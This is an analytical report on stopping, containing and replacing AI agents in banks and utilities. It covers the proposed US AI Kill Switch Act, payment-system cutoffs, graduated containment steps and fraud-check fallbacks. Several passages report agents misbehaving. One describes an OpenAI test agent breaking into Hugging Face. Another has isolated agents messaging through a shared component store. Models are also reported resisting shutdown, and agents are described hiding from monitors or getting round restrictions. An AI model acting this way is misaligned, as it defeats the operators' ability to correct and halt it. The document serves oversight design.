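The word "irreversible" narrows the duty further. Freshfields also lists death and serious harm to health among the harms that make an incident serious. If a pump agent left a town without water for a day and nobody fell ill, the disruption would probably be reversible and fall outside Article 73, though it could still be significant under NIS2. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but a bank using one of these models may not hear of them.

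### The American kill-switch bill

In the United States, no AI-specific law lets a public authority halt a running AI system, although an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create that power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test.

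The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill probably wouldn't cover a bank that bought access to a model for its own fraud agent, but it might cover the bank's supplier.

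Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require such companies to maintain the ability to stop the model producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. The companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident.

Four kinds of event count as covered incidents, provided they happen outside structured testing:

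- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

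Once the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order any of the four measures, in proportion to the incident. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

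The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. A bank or utility that relied on the model would have no right to use either procedure itself. If the company took the full 48 hours to ask and the department took the full five days to answer, the bank or utility could be without the model for a week even if the request succeeded.

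The bill requires the department, when it writes the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The department must also consider requiring a range of milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. But the section on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. A department that read this narrowly could weigh the danger from the model without weighing the outages its order could cause at utilities that use the model. An earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to consider such disruption when they shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

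### Arguments over the bill

Supporters argue that no current law guarantees that the largest AI companies can shut down their own systems. In statements published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, they call for Congress to act before a crisis forces it to. One also argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. Banks and utilities might prefer such a supplier, but they would also want to know how much notice they would get before it stopped an agent.

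Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, objects to a bill, saying it would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The bill does require the department to find that an incident has occurred and to act in proportion. But its definition of loss of control sets no minimum amount of harm. Read literally, it could cover an agent that persistently paid invoices in an order its operator did not intend. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes the power as aimed at models that endanger human life or the economy, which is narrower than the bill's definition of loss of control.

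TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) says a shutdown order raises concerns about business continuity for firms that depend on the models. This may be the most serious objection for a load-bearing agent, because the department would decide when to stop the model while the bank or utility remained responsible for the service.

Perez thinks the bill does too little in other respects. The department could act only after an incident, not when harm was imminent. Its orders would bind the company that runs the model but not the cloud companies or other firms whose equipment the agent uses. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI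 had not released, while the bill exempts structured testing and covers technology that companies offer to others.

By 5 October at least ten more representatives had joined Moran as cosponsors, and the House had held no roll-call vote, according to PolicyRisk. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

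### Cutting agents off from the financial system

An authority could also leave an agent running but stop it from spending money. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that withdrawing access to payment systems could serve as a de facto kill switch. Denton works in the Bank's payments operations, but the post gives a personal view, not Bank policy.

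The argument for blocking agents through the financial system is that most payments pass through a few card networks, banks and messaging systems, which already have to watch for money laundering and block people under sanctions. The same companies could watch for and block agents. An agent without money could not hire people, buy computing power to copy itself or pay for advertising. Its access would also be simple to restore if the fears about it proved wrong.

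Denton lists several possible tools. Authorities could require people to register digital wallets that agents control, restrict what those wallets may buy, or cap the number and value of their payments. Payment companies could flag unusual activity by agents and refer it to staff. Authorities could also prepare powers to refuse service to agents in high-risk situations. A central bank might hold the powers that concern financial stability, while a consumer regulator might keep the register of wallets. Another option is a new authority for AI agents.

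Agents can get around these controls by using cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most useful purchases still require ordinary money, so authorities could watch the exchanges where people convert between the two. Payment companies would also have to recognise which payments come from agents, which is hard when an agent uses its owner's login. And an agent can do harm without spending anything, as an OpenAI agent did when it broke into Hugging Face.

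The proposal suits agents that act for customers. If a card network blocked a faulty shopping agent, its owner could still shop in person. A bank's own payment-routing agent, however, needs the payment system for everything it does, so withdrawing access would have the same effect as shutting it down. The measure would have almost no effect on the pump-scheduling agent, which makes no payments.

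## Narrowing an agent's powers while the service keeps running

Many faults do not justify shutting an agent down. If an agent corrects payment messages well but has started to change account numbers, a bank could take away its power to change account numbers and let it keep correcting messages. To do this, the bank needs a point at which it can intervene, and it should decide beforehand which powers to remove first.

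### Where an operator can halt an agent

The six places Perez identifies differ in who controls them and how much keeps running afterwards. The last column of the table shows the likely effect on others who share the same equipment.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What stops | What continues | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model supplier | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | Other agents using the model, unless the supplier can block just one |
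| Tool connections | Operator | Actions through that connection | The program, which may retry or use another tool | Other software that shares the same login |
| Program's server | Operator or cloud company | The program on that server | The model, and any copy of the program elsewhere | Other programs on the server |
| Model's servers | Model supplier | Answers to the program's requests | The program, with its tool calls already sent | Every customer those servers handle |
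| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | In principle, all work on those chips | Programs running on other machines | Every other model on the chips |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | All equipment on that supply | Effects the agent has already had elsewhere | Every other user of the site |

The tool connections suit partial containment best, because the operator controls them and can close one while leaving the rest open. The agent's program is ordinary software, so cancelling its password for a system blocks its access whatever text the model produces. Instructing the model is much less reliable. In an experiment that Perez cites, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in their standing instructions instead of the user's message.

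Cancelling an agent's permission may not end its access immediately. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, warns that the cancellation may be slow to reach a task that has lost its connection. It recommends short-lived permissions for high-risk work. If permissions last five minutes, the agent loses its access within five minutes even if the cancellation never arrives. But the service that renews the permissions then becomes load-bearing too, because the agents stop working if it fails.

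When a supplier halts an agent, it usually interrupts other uses of the same model too. Perez cites a proposal to give agents separate channels, which a supplier could close without cutting off people. Bank staff who use the model as an assistant would then keep their access, but the bank's other agents would lose theirs.

No AI law in Perez's survey covers the chips that AI systems run on. Export controls restrict who can acquire advanced chips, but not how the owners run them. Some researchers propose chips that need regular licence renewals to keep working, but a missed renewal could stop an essential service even when its agent has no fault. Cutting the power is also crude and can destroy logs that investigators need.

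Perez acknowledges that the list is incomplete. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared store of software components. An operator of several agents also needs to be able to close such channels.

### From closer logging to shutdown

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four levels of containment, in order of severity. At the first, the agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and people check its high-risk decisions. At the second, it finishes its current tasks but cannot make new plans. At the third, it loses some tools or gets read-only versions of them. At the fourth, it runs in isolation, where its tools return realistic responses but change nothing outside. *MI9* reserves termination for cases in which these levels fail. Wang and colleagues, who worked in model-risk management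 at Barclays, note that abruptly stopping a trading agent can leave the firm exposed to price movements that its next trade would have offset.

*AGENTSAFE*, by Khan, Joyce and Habiba of IBM (2025), describes a series of increasingly strict controls. The operator starts by slowing individual tool calls, and can then pause the agent, cut it off from sensitive resources and, as a last resort, use a kill switch that the agent cannot reverse. The paper also describes read-only modes and the quarantine of any tool linked to a suspected incident.

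These proposals, with spending caps and a fallback added, form a sequence of eight measures. The conditions below are illustrative, and each operator would need to set its own thresholds.

| Measure | Start when | End when | Cost to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closer logging | A monitor flags unusual behaviour but nobody has confirmed harm | Staff find a harmless explanation | Storage and slight delay |
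| 2. Lower rate and value caps | The behaviour continues, or staff confirm a small error | Errors stay low for a full business cycle | Work above the caps waits |
| 3. Human approval | Errors cluster in one kind of action that reviewers can judge | Reviewers pass an agreed number of actions without correction | Reviewers limit the volume |
| 4. Read-only access to the affected system | Reviewers miss errors, or the agent acts without approval | The agent's drafts consistently match what staff enter | Staff make every change |
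| 5. Removal of one tool | The agent misuses what it reads, or the tool may be compromised | Staff have repaired and tested the tool or the agent | Staff do that task unaided |
| 6. Isolation of one agent | The agent gets round a restriction | It handles test cases correctly | The service loses that agent's capacity |
| 7. Transfer to a fallback | Several agents share the fault, or its cause is unknown | Staff know the cause, and the agent passes a small live trial | Lower volume or quality |
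| 8. Shutdown | The agent keeps acting after losing its work, or isolation may not hold | Staff have rebuilt and tested the agent | Little more than step 7 if the fallback works; otherwise the whole function |

The conditions for lifting a restriction should be stricter than the conditions for imposing it. Otherwise, an agent near the threshold could gain and lose the same power several times an hour. Sharma and Shah recommend a gap between the two thresholds for this reason. A bank might require approval once its monitors flag 30 suspicious changes in an hour, and lift the requirement only after a full day with fewer than five.

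The steps are easier to apply with some preparation. In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. A bank that divided the work this way could suspend the acting agent and keep the reading one. The agencies also advise against letting agents write to their own logs, since closer logging does little good if the agent can alter the record.

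The table omits *MI9*'s block on new plans because the block suits agents with long tasks. Under it, the pump-scheduling agent could finish today's schedule while staff wrote tomorrow's, but an agent that repairs each payment in seconds would effectively be paused.

### An agent that alters payee details

Suppose a bank splits 500 rejected payments an hour equally among five copies of an agent, which repair them. In 400 cases, the fault is in the payment message, such as a missing reference. In the other 100, the payee's details are out of date, often because a merger has changed a bank code, and the agents correct them through a payee-records tool. One morning the agents also start replacing account numbers with those of whichever payee has the most similar name.

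Three staff are on duty. In an hour, each can approve 20 proposed changes, enter 10 corrections that an agent has drafted, or repair 6 payments unaided. The fallback, an older program with fixed rules, can repair 240 of the 400 message faults. The bank can tolerate at most 1,000 payments waiting for repair.

| State of the service after each step | Processed per hour | Left waiting per hour | Time until 1,000 wait | What can still go wrong |
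|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closer logging | 500 | 0 | No limit | Up to 100 wrong payees an hour |
| 2. Cap of 20 payee changes an hour, each on a payment of £500 or less | 420 | 80 | 12.5 hours | Up to 20 wrong payees an hour, worth £10,000 at most |
| 3. Approval of every payee change | 460 | 40 | 25 hours | Reviewers miss a wrong change |
| 4. Read-only payee records | 430 | 70 | 14 hours | Staff copy a wrong draft |
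| 5. No payee-records tool | 418 | 82 | 12 hours | An agent writes a new account number into the message |
| 6. One copy isolated as well | 338 | 162 | 6 hours | Another copy does the same |
| 7. Fallback takes over | 258 | 242 | 4 hours | The old program makes its own errors |
| 8. Shutdown, with the fallback running | 258 | 242 | 4 hours | As in step 7 |

A stronger measure can slow the service less than a weaker one. Human approval allows 60 payee changes an hour, three times as many as the cap, so the bank might reasonably go from step 1 straight to step 3. The reviewers would need to see the customer's original order beside each change, because a wrong payee with a similar name can look right.

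Step 5 might not end the fault, because the agents could put the new account number directly into the payment message. The table assumes that one copy does this and that the bank isolates that copy in step 6. The fixed rule suggested earlier for payment-routing agents, which rejects any change of payee, would have prevented the problem, but staff would then have to handle the few legitimate changes.

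If the fallback is running, a full shutdown affects customers no more than step 7 does, but the bank can no longer watch the agents work on test cases. Without a fallback, only the three staff would be left to repair payments. They would repair 18 an hour, and the queue would reach 1,000 in about two hours.

The bank does not have to try the steps in order. Ten minutes at step 1 could let about 17 altered payments through. If the new account numbers all belonged to one unfamiliar payee, which would suggest an attack, the bank should probably remove the tool or transfer the work immediately. If the queue approached its limit at any step, the bank could return unrepaired payments to customers. This would protect their money, but they would have to send the payments again.

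### Cells and staged releases

In step 6, the bank could isolate one copy because each copy handled its own share of the payments. Engineers call such a unit a cell. Each cell has its own agent, login, queue and caps, so a fault in one need not affect the others. In the earlier exposure example, a faulty agent sent £720,000 to the wrong places in 12 minutes. If the bank had split the same traffic equally among ten cells, a fault in one would have misdirected £72,000. The other nine cells would each need about 11% spare capacity to take over its work.

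A staged release limits the damage from a change in the same way. The bank uses a new model or new instructions for 1% of traffic first, then perhaps for 10% and 50%. In the same example, a fault that appeared at the first stage would expose £7,200.

A small first stage also takes longer to reveal a fault. At five payments a second, 1% of the traffic is three payments a minute. If the new version gets 2% of payments wrong, it will make an error about every 17 minutes, compared with every 10 seconds if it handled all the traffic. If it gets one payment in 10,000 wrong, the first error will take more than two days to appear, on average. A one-hour trial would probably miss that fault, and any trial that avoided payday would miss faults that only payday traffic triggers.

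Neither method helps much if the cells share the faulty part. A supplier that updates the model for every cell at once bypasses the bank's staged release. The system that sets the agents' permissions can also be a shared weakness. Sharma and Shah note that one central control service gives every agent the same rules, but its failure affects them all. Regional services limit how far such failures spread, though the withdrawal of a permission may reach some regions late. They say that under either design, agents must not treat the loss of the control service as permission to act without it. A load-bearing agent would therefore need to store a safe set of rules locally, or losing the control service would also stop the payments.

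### Simulated tests and live use

*MI9* is the only one of the three proposals with test results, and its tests were simulations. Google's Gemini models wrote 1,033 scenarios, generated records of the agents' actions and judged the outcomes. According to Wang and colleagues, *MI9* detected 99.81% of the violations. Two combinations of existing monitoring tools and a rule engine detected 93.98% and 68.52%. The comparison favours *MI9* somewhat, because it received information about the agents' goals and plans that the other systems did not.

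For containment, the share of harmful attempts that a system blocks matters more than the share it detects. *MI9* blocked 57.8%, compared with 11.6% and 2.0% for the alternatives, but about two in five attempts still got through. Detecting an altered payment after it settles may help the bank recover the money, but it does not prevent the loss.

The tests are also weak evidence about false alarms in a real service. Wang and colleagues report that only 0.0121% of detections were false, but their scenarios deliberately contained violations, which may be far rarer in live use. They did not measure whether the agents completed their tasks, so the results do not show how well a service runs under each level of containment. They acknowledge that the system still needs validation in live use.

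An example scoring scheme in the appendix of *MI9* rates customer-facing work as the highest-risk setting. A bank that copied the scheme without considering the harm an interruption would cause might impose the tightest restrictions on the agents its customers depend on most.

Khan and colleagues present a plan for testing *AGENTSAFE* with 50 to 100 scenarios, but no results. Their most useful idea for an essential service is a guaranteed time to halt. In their example, a hospital's agent that tries to open records without consent must stop within 200 milliseconds, 99.9% of the time. An operator could include such a figure when estimating how long a changeover takes. However, 100 tests could not establish that reliability, because an operator would need about 3,000 successful halts in a row to be 95% confident of it.

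Sharma and Shah propose an architecture but report no test results. Many of the individual measures, including rate limits, read-only access and staged releases, are routine in ordinary software, but evidence is lacking for the whole sequence applied to an AI agent in a live service. Slightly more evidence supports starting with closer observation. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations by agents, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

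### Why a trading firm can leave the market

Algorithmic trading has used emergency stops for longer, mostly on fixed programs and statistical models. Under an EU regulation from 2017, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately on every market where they trade, though this does not reverse completed trades. They must also know which algorithm sent each order, so they can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

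A faulty trading program can lose a large amount of money before anyone stops it, as happened at the American firm Knight Capital in 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the last one. On 1 August, orders reaching the eighth server activated old, defective code. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

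The failure of Knight's router, which was not an AI agent, is a warning about cells and staged releases. The fault began on only one of eight servers, but that server had no effective cap on its trading. The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff then removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too and increased the losses. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works with the rest of the system.

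Knight could have stopped trading without stopping the market. When a trading firm cancels its orders, other firms still offer to buy and sell, and its clients can use another broker. EU rules allow even firms that have agreed to quote prices continuously to stop when technical problems prevent them from managing their risks. A firm that stops trading still has to deal with the investments it already holds. Withdrawal also becomes dangerous when many firms withdraw together, as happened in the American "flash crash" of May 2010.

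A bank's customers cannot switch so quickly, because another bank cannot pay their wages or rent from their existing accounts. If the operator of a national payment system withdrew, every bank that relied on it would need another route at the same moment. Cancelling all waiting payments would itself interrupt the service. A payment operator therefore needs to be able to stop one kind of payment, or one cell, while the rest continue.

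## Keeping fraud checks running when the agent is suspended

A bank that takes a faulty fraud agent out of service still receives payments every second, some of them fraudulent. It has to decide beforehand whether to let those payments through unchecked, refuse them all or check them with a simpler system. The right choice depends partly on what the agent was doing, because in most banks a conventional model has already scored a payment before an agent sees it.

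### From score to investigation

Suppose a customer orders a £400 transfer to a new payee. A scoring model compares the order with the customer's past payments and with known frauds, and scores it 870 out of 1,000. Under its decision rule, the bank approves payments scoring below 700, refuses those above 950 and holds the rest, so it holds this one. An investigator then checks the customer's device and recent logins and the payee's account, perhaps calls the customer, and releases or cancels the payment. A card payment in a shop leaves no time for a hold, so the bank approves or declines it at once and investigates later.

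AI agents work mainly at the investigation stage. RegTech Analyst's *AI governance takes centre stage in payments* summarises a 2026 conference panel with speakers from BNY and Quantifind, which sells fraud-detection software. They said that machine-learning models find the patterns, generative AI speeds up investigations and summarises case files, and people make the final decisions. Quantifind's speaker described AI that rescored old alerts and cleared nearly 70% of the false ones. This figure comes from a vendor and doesn't show how many real frauds the AI cleared by mistake.

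Frontier Enterprise's opinion article *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch?* claims that every large bank in Southeast Asia runs software that makes decisions, such as declining transactions, often with no person involved. The article names no banks, and some of this software may be scoring models with a decision rule attached.

If an agent only investigates held payments, suspending it leaves the fraud score and the decision rule in place, and only the held payments pile up. If the agent decides on payments itself, the bank needs another way to decide on every payment while the agent is suspended.

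### What can take over

If nothing takes over from the suspended agent, payments either go through unchecked (the fraud check fails open) or stop (it fails closed). A fault at PayPal led to both in August 2025. PaymentsJournal's *PayPal Disruption Leads to Fraud Surge at German Banks* relays a newspaper report that PayPal's filter for fraudulent direct debits, which collect money from customers' bank accounts, wholly or largely failed. Unchecked debits reached German banks, and several of them responded by halting all PayPal debits. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* lists Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank and DZ-Bank among these banks and reports that merchants had to wait for their money.

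The newspaper put the blocked payments at more than €10 billion, but an anonymous banking source gave Reuters a much wider range, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. Either figure would measure blocked payments rather than fraud. The banks lifted their blocks after two days, according to Frank on Fraud's *Paypal Fraud Glitch* (2025). AI agents played no known part, but the case shows how one company failing open, even by accident, can push others to fail closed.

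As a middle course, a bank could apply fixed rules, such as refusing any payment above £1,000 to a new payee or a fifth card payment within ten minutes. Such rules are quick to run and easy to audit, but they are crude, and criminals can work out the limits by trial and error. They may also block payments made by customers' own AI agents. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems treat a rapid series of payment requests as a sign of a hijacked account, although a shopping agent can legitimately produce the same pattern in seconds.

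An earlier model usually distinguishes fraud from valid payments better than fixed rules do. This could be last year's scoring model or the current one without the agent. The bank has to keep supplying it with data in the format it requires and testing it against recent frauds. Otherwise the model may no longer work with the systems around it, as happened with Knight Capital's old trading code.

### Stand-in processing

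For card payments, the card network can decide on the bank's behalf. This arrangement, stand-in processing, is as old as Visa's network, and every bank that issues cards on that network has it, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The shop sends the card details and the amount to its own bank, known as the acquirer. The acquirer sends an authorisation request to Visa, as PYMNTS's *How AI Helps Visa ‘Step In’ (Smartly) When Issuers Go Offline* describes.
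2. Visa forwards the request to the issuer, the bank that issued the card, and waits for an answer.
3. If no usable answer comes, the network takes over. A patent document, *System, method, and computer program product for stand-in processing*, lists three triggers: the issuer's system rejects the message, fails to answer in time or is unavailable.
4. The network checks the request against limits that the issuer set in advance, such as a maximum number of payments, and approves or declines it within milliseconds.
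5. The shop receives the answer through the acquirer as usual, and the customer notices nothing.
6. When the issuer is back, the network sends it a record of the decisions. The issuer updates its customers' balances and looks for frauds that got through.

Many issuers hire a processor to run their card systems, and the processor, like the network, can stand in by applying pre-set rules. Marqeta's *Keeping transactions moving* describes one such service.

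Suspending a fraud agent does not by itself trigger stand-in processing, because the bank's authorisation system still responds to payment requests. The bank would have to disconnect that system. Visa's *Smarter STIP* lists planned outages among the triggers, so this is possible, but the bank would also lose its other checks. For example, the card network does not normally have a customer's current balance, so it may approve a payment that the customer cannot cover. The network also cannot stand in for bank transfers, which do not pass through it.

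Card networks have replaced some of the fixed limits with AI. When Visa launched its version in 2020, it claimed that declines could fall by up to 50% in some cases, according to Finextra's *Visa uses AI to reduce declined transactions during service outages*. Visa also claims that the system matches issuers' approval decisions with up to 95% accuracy. Mastercard advertises a rival that considers over 200 variables. Both products are scoring models, not agents. All these figures come from the vendors, and none measures how much fraud the systems catch. The 95% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often issuers approve payments. If an issuer approved 95% of requests, a program that approved everything would match it 95% of the time.

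### What an hour without the agent costs

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments an hour, of which 100 are fraudulent and worth £400 each. Its agent makes the final decision on every payment. It catches 80% of the fraud and refuses 0.5% of valid payments. The bank's fixed rules catch half the fraud and refuse 2% of valid payments, and an earlier model falls between the two. All these rates are invented. The last column assumes that criminals notice the change and make five times as many attempts.

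| Who decides | Fraud caught | Valid payments refused per hour | Fraud loss per hour | Fraud loss with five times the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 80% | about 500 | £8,000 | £40,000 |
| Earlier model | 70% | about 1,000 | £12,000 | £60,000 |
| Fixed rules | 50% | about 2,000 | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| Nobody (fail-open) | None | None | £40,000 | £200,000 |
| Nobody (fail-closed) | All | 99,900 | None | None |

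The rules save £20,000 an hour compared with failing open, but they refuse about 2,000 valid payments. They are worth using if a wrongful refusal costs the bank and its customers less than about £10 on average. Failing closed would save the remaining £20,000 but refuse another 97,900 valid payments, so it would make sense only if each refusal cost less than about 20p. Even with five times the fraud, that threshold would rise to only about £1. A bank with working rules therefore has little reason to fail closed across the whole service, though it might do so for one kind of payment.

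For example, suppose 5% of valid payments and 80% of frauds go to new payees. If the bank refused all payments to new payees and approved the rest, it would lose £8,000 an hour, the same as with the agent. But it would refuse about 5,000 valid payments, ten times as many as the agent does, including most house deposits and first payments to a builder.

A suspension also costs more per hour once criminals notice it. If the bank relies on its rules for six hours and criminals notice after two, it loses £40,000 in the first two hours and £400,000 in the next four. At the normal rate of attempts, the agent would have let through £48,000 of fraud over the same six hours. The estimate of losses under the rules may be too low. It assumes the rules keep catching half the fraud, but criminals who discover that the bank refuses payments above £1,000 will send £990 instead.

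These figures also help a bank decide whether to suspend a faulty agent. If a fault cut the agent's catch rate from 80% to 60% but did not increase its wrongful refusals, the agent would still catch more fraud and wrongly refuse fewer payments than the rules. The bank could keep the agent running while preparing the earlier model. Average performance is misleading, though, if an attacker has hijacked the agent, because the agent may approve that attacker's payments while judging all others as well as before.

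### The duty to monitor payments

Banks are the first to bear losses from unauthorised payments, such as those a thief makes with stolen login details. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed this on 15 October 2026 in a case about a Polish customer who had lost about €700 to a fake banking website. The court's *Payment services* (2026) explains that a bank must refund such a payment by the end of the next business day even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent, though it can try to recover the money from the customer afterwards. It may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports its grounds to the authorities. A bank that lets payments through while its fraud checks are down therefore has to fund these refunds almost immediately.

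A new EU Payment Services Regulation would go further and regulate the fraud check itself. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the text on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* (2026) gives the same date. A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and Parliament has listed the final vote for 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably not before autumn 2028. Detailed technical standards on monitoring are due 12 months after entry into force, according to Sartor and Orban's *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (2026).

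Under Article 83 of the text the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, the payer's bank must monitor each payment for fraud before executing it, and the payee's bank must run its own check before releasing the money. A bank that skips its check is liable for the payer's loss. If the payer's bank cannot show that both banks checked the payment, it must refund the payer. In either case, payers lose their protection only if they acted fraudulently.

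Letting payments through unchecked while the agent is suspended would therefore cost a bank more than it does now. A customer who is tricked into making a payment has still authorised it, and the new regulation requires a refund mainly where the criminal posed as the customer's own bank. A victim who paid a fake investment adviser would usually bear the loss, but the bank would have to cover it if it had not monitored the payment at all. The regulation excuses banks from some liabilities in abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances, but only under its chapters on authorising and executing payments, and the monitoring duty is in a different chapter.

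The text does not require banks to monitor with AI, so fixed rules could be enough. The rules would have to draw on the customer's previous payments and account access, and consider at least stolen login details, the payment amount, known fraud scenarios, signs of malware and, where the bank supplied the device or software, its abnormal use. A fallback that checked only amounts would not meet these requirements. A bank that already runs a broad set of rules alongside its agent would find it easier to show that its checks were adequate after a suspension than one that had to assemble them in a hurry.

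While the payer's bank relies on its fallback, the payee's bank offers some protection. It may return money that it has good reason to suspect, and must do so when the evidence is clear and incontrovertible. Although it can examine the payee's account and the payer's name, it can't see the payer's usual habits or device, which often reveal a stolen login.

### Powers to refuse and to hold

The same text makes it hard to fail closed. Under Article 65, a bank may not refuse an authorised payment that meets the conditions of the customer's contract unless the law provides otherwise. It must suspend a payment when it has "objectively justified reasons" to suspect fraud, and it bears the loss if it has such reasons and does nothing. A payment is not suspicious just because it is unusual. A bank that refused every payment because its agent was off would have no grounds for suspecting most of them.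 A new payee would not be sufficient grounds by itself either, which casts doubt on the fallback of refusing all payments to new payees.

A bank could not fall back on lowering the spending limits that customers have set in their contracts, because Article 51 forbids it to change them unilaterally. But it could ask for two proofs of identity on payments that it usually exempts, since Article 85 leaves exemptions to the bank. That would stop many thieves with stolen card numbers, but it would not help customers whom a criminal has tricked into making the payment themselves.

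A hold gives the bank time to investigate, but how much time depends on the type of payment.

| Payment | Longest hold by the payer's bank | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU instant transfer | Ten seconds, including any notice of refusal | Justified suspicion of fraud |
| Other EU transfers, under the new regulation | Until the end of the next business day | Justified suspicion, and an effort to contact the payer |
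| UK transfer | Until the end of the fourth business day after the order | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer |

Britain introduced its longer delay in October 2024. If a customer orders a transfer on a Monday, the bank must normally deliver the money by the end of Tuesday. If by then it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster is behind the order, it can wait until the end of Friday while it contacts the customer or the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless the law forbids that, and must pay any interest or charges the delay causes. It must not hold the payment longer than it needs to.

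For an investigating agent, the British delay can lengthen *T*, the time before something else must take over. The invented bank with 5,000 alerts a day and staff for 1,000 had a *T* of six hours because it promised to resolve each alert within 24 hours. If it could take four days over each alert, the queue could grow to 4,000 before later alerts missed the deadline. The queue grows by 4,000 a day, so *T* would be 24 hours. This assumes that every alert gives the bank reasonable grounds for suspicion and that staff work every day. If many alerts did not give such grounds, the bank would have to release those payments much sooner.

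The extra time does not help with payments that nobody has flagged. Losing an agent gives the bank no evidence about any particular payment, so the bank could not use the power to hold all its payments until the agent came back. In the EU, an investigator would gain useful time only if the customer accepted a slower transfer instead of the refused instant payment.

Lawful holds can still count as a disruption if there are many of them. If a British bank's impact tolerance includes a limit on the number of delayed payments, the bank would have to count held payments towards it, whatever the reason for each delay. In Singapore, the proposal to count partial disruption towards the four-hour yearly limit could have a similar effect if a bank held a large share of its payments because its agent was suspended. A few hundred holds a day for specific suspicions would be ordinary fraud control under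 either regime.

### Wrongful refusals as lost service

A customer whose payment is wrongly refused has lost service, even when the bank's systems show 100% uptime. In the example, the agent completes 99.5% of valid payments and the fixed rules complete 98%. If refusals are independent, a customer who makes ten valid payments has about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal under the fixed rules, compared with 5% under the agent.

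These refusals are often not independent. A rule that refuses a customer's payment to a new landlord will refuse it again an hour later, and it will do the same to everyone who moves house that day. The average of 2% then hides a small group of people who cannot pay at all. A bank can find them by counting customers with repeated refusals as well as refused payments, and can give them a way to reach staff who can override the rule. The bank's impact tolerance could also include the share of valid payments that are completed, although the bank learns which refused payments were valid only after investigating them or hearing from the customers.

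### Attackers who want the agent off

A criminal who knows that the fallback is weaker has a reason to trigger it. Criminals making 500 attempts an hour would get £40,000 past the agent and £100,000 past the fixed rules, so forcing a suspension would gain them £60,000 an hour. It might also be easy, because the automatic stop described earlier takes effect after 30 alarms in a minute, and an attacker could set those off with 30 small, deliberately suspicious payments from stolen accounts. An attacker who wanted disruption instead of money would look for a bank that fails closed.

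This scenario is hypothetical, but criminals already probe fraud controls and, as Frontier Enterprise points out, learn from each block where the boundary lies. The article also asks whether a bank could tell a failing agent from an attack. In the first minutes the bank often could not, because both produce a burst of alarms.

The bank can make the tactic less rewarding. It could count alarms by source, so that if 30 come from a few linked accounts, it blocks those accounts and leaves the agent running. It could also suspend the agent for one group of payments at a time, and apply its strictest lawful rules for the first hour of a suspension, with tighter caps on the total sent to new payees. Keeping the switch to stricter rules secret would help for a while, but criminals who test the bank's limits every day would soon notice a different pattern of refusals.

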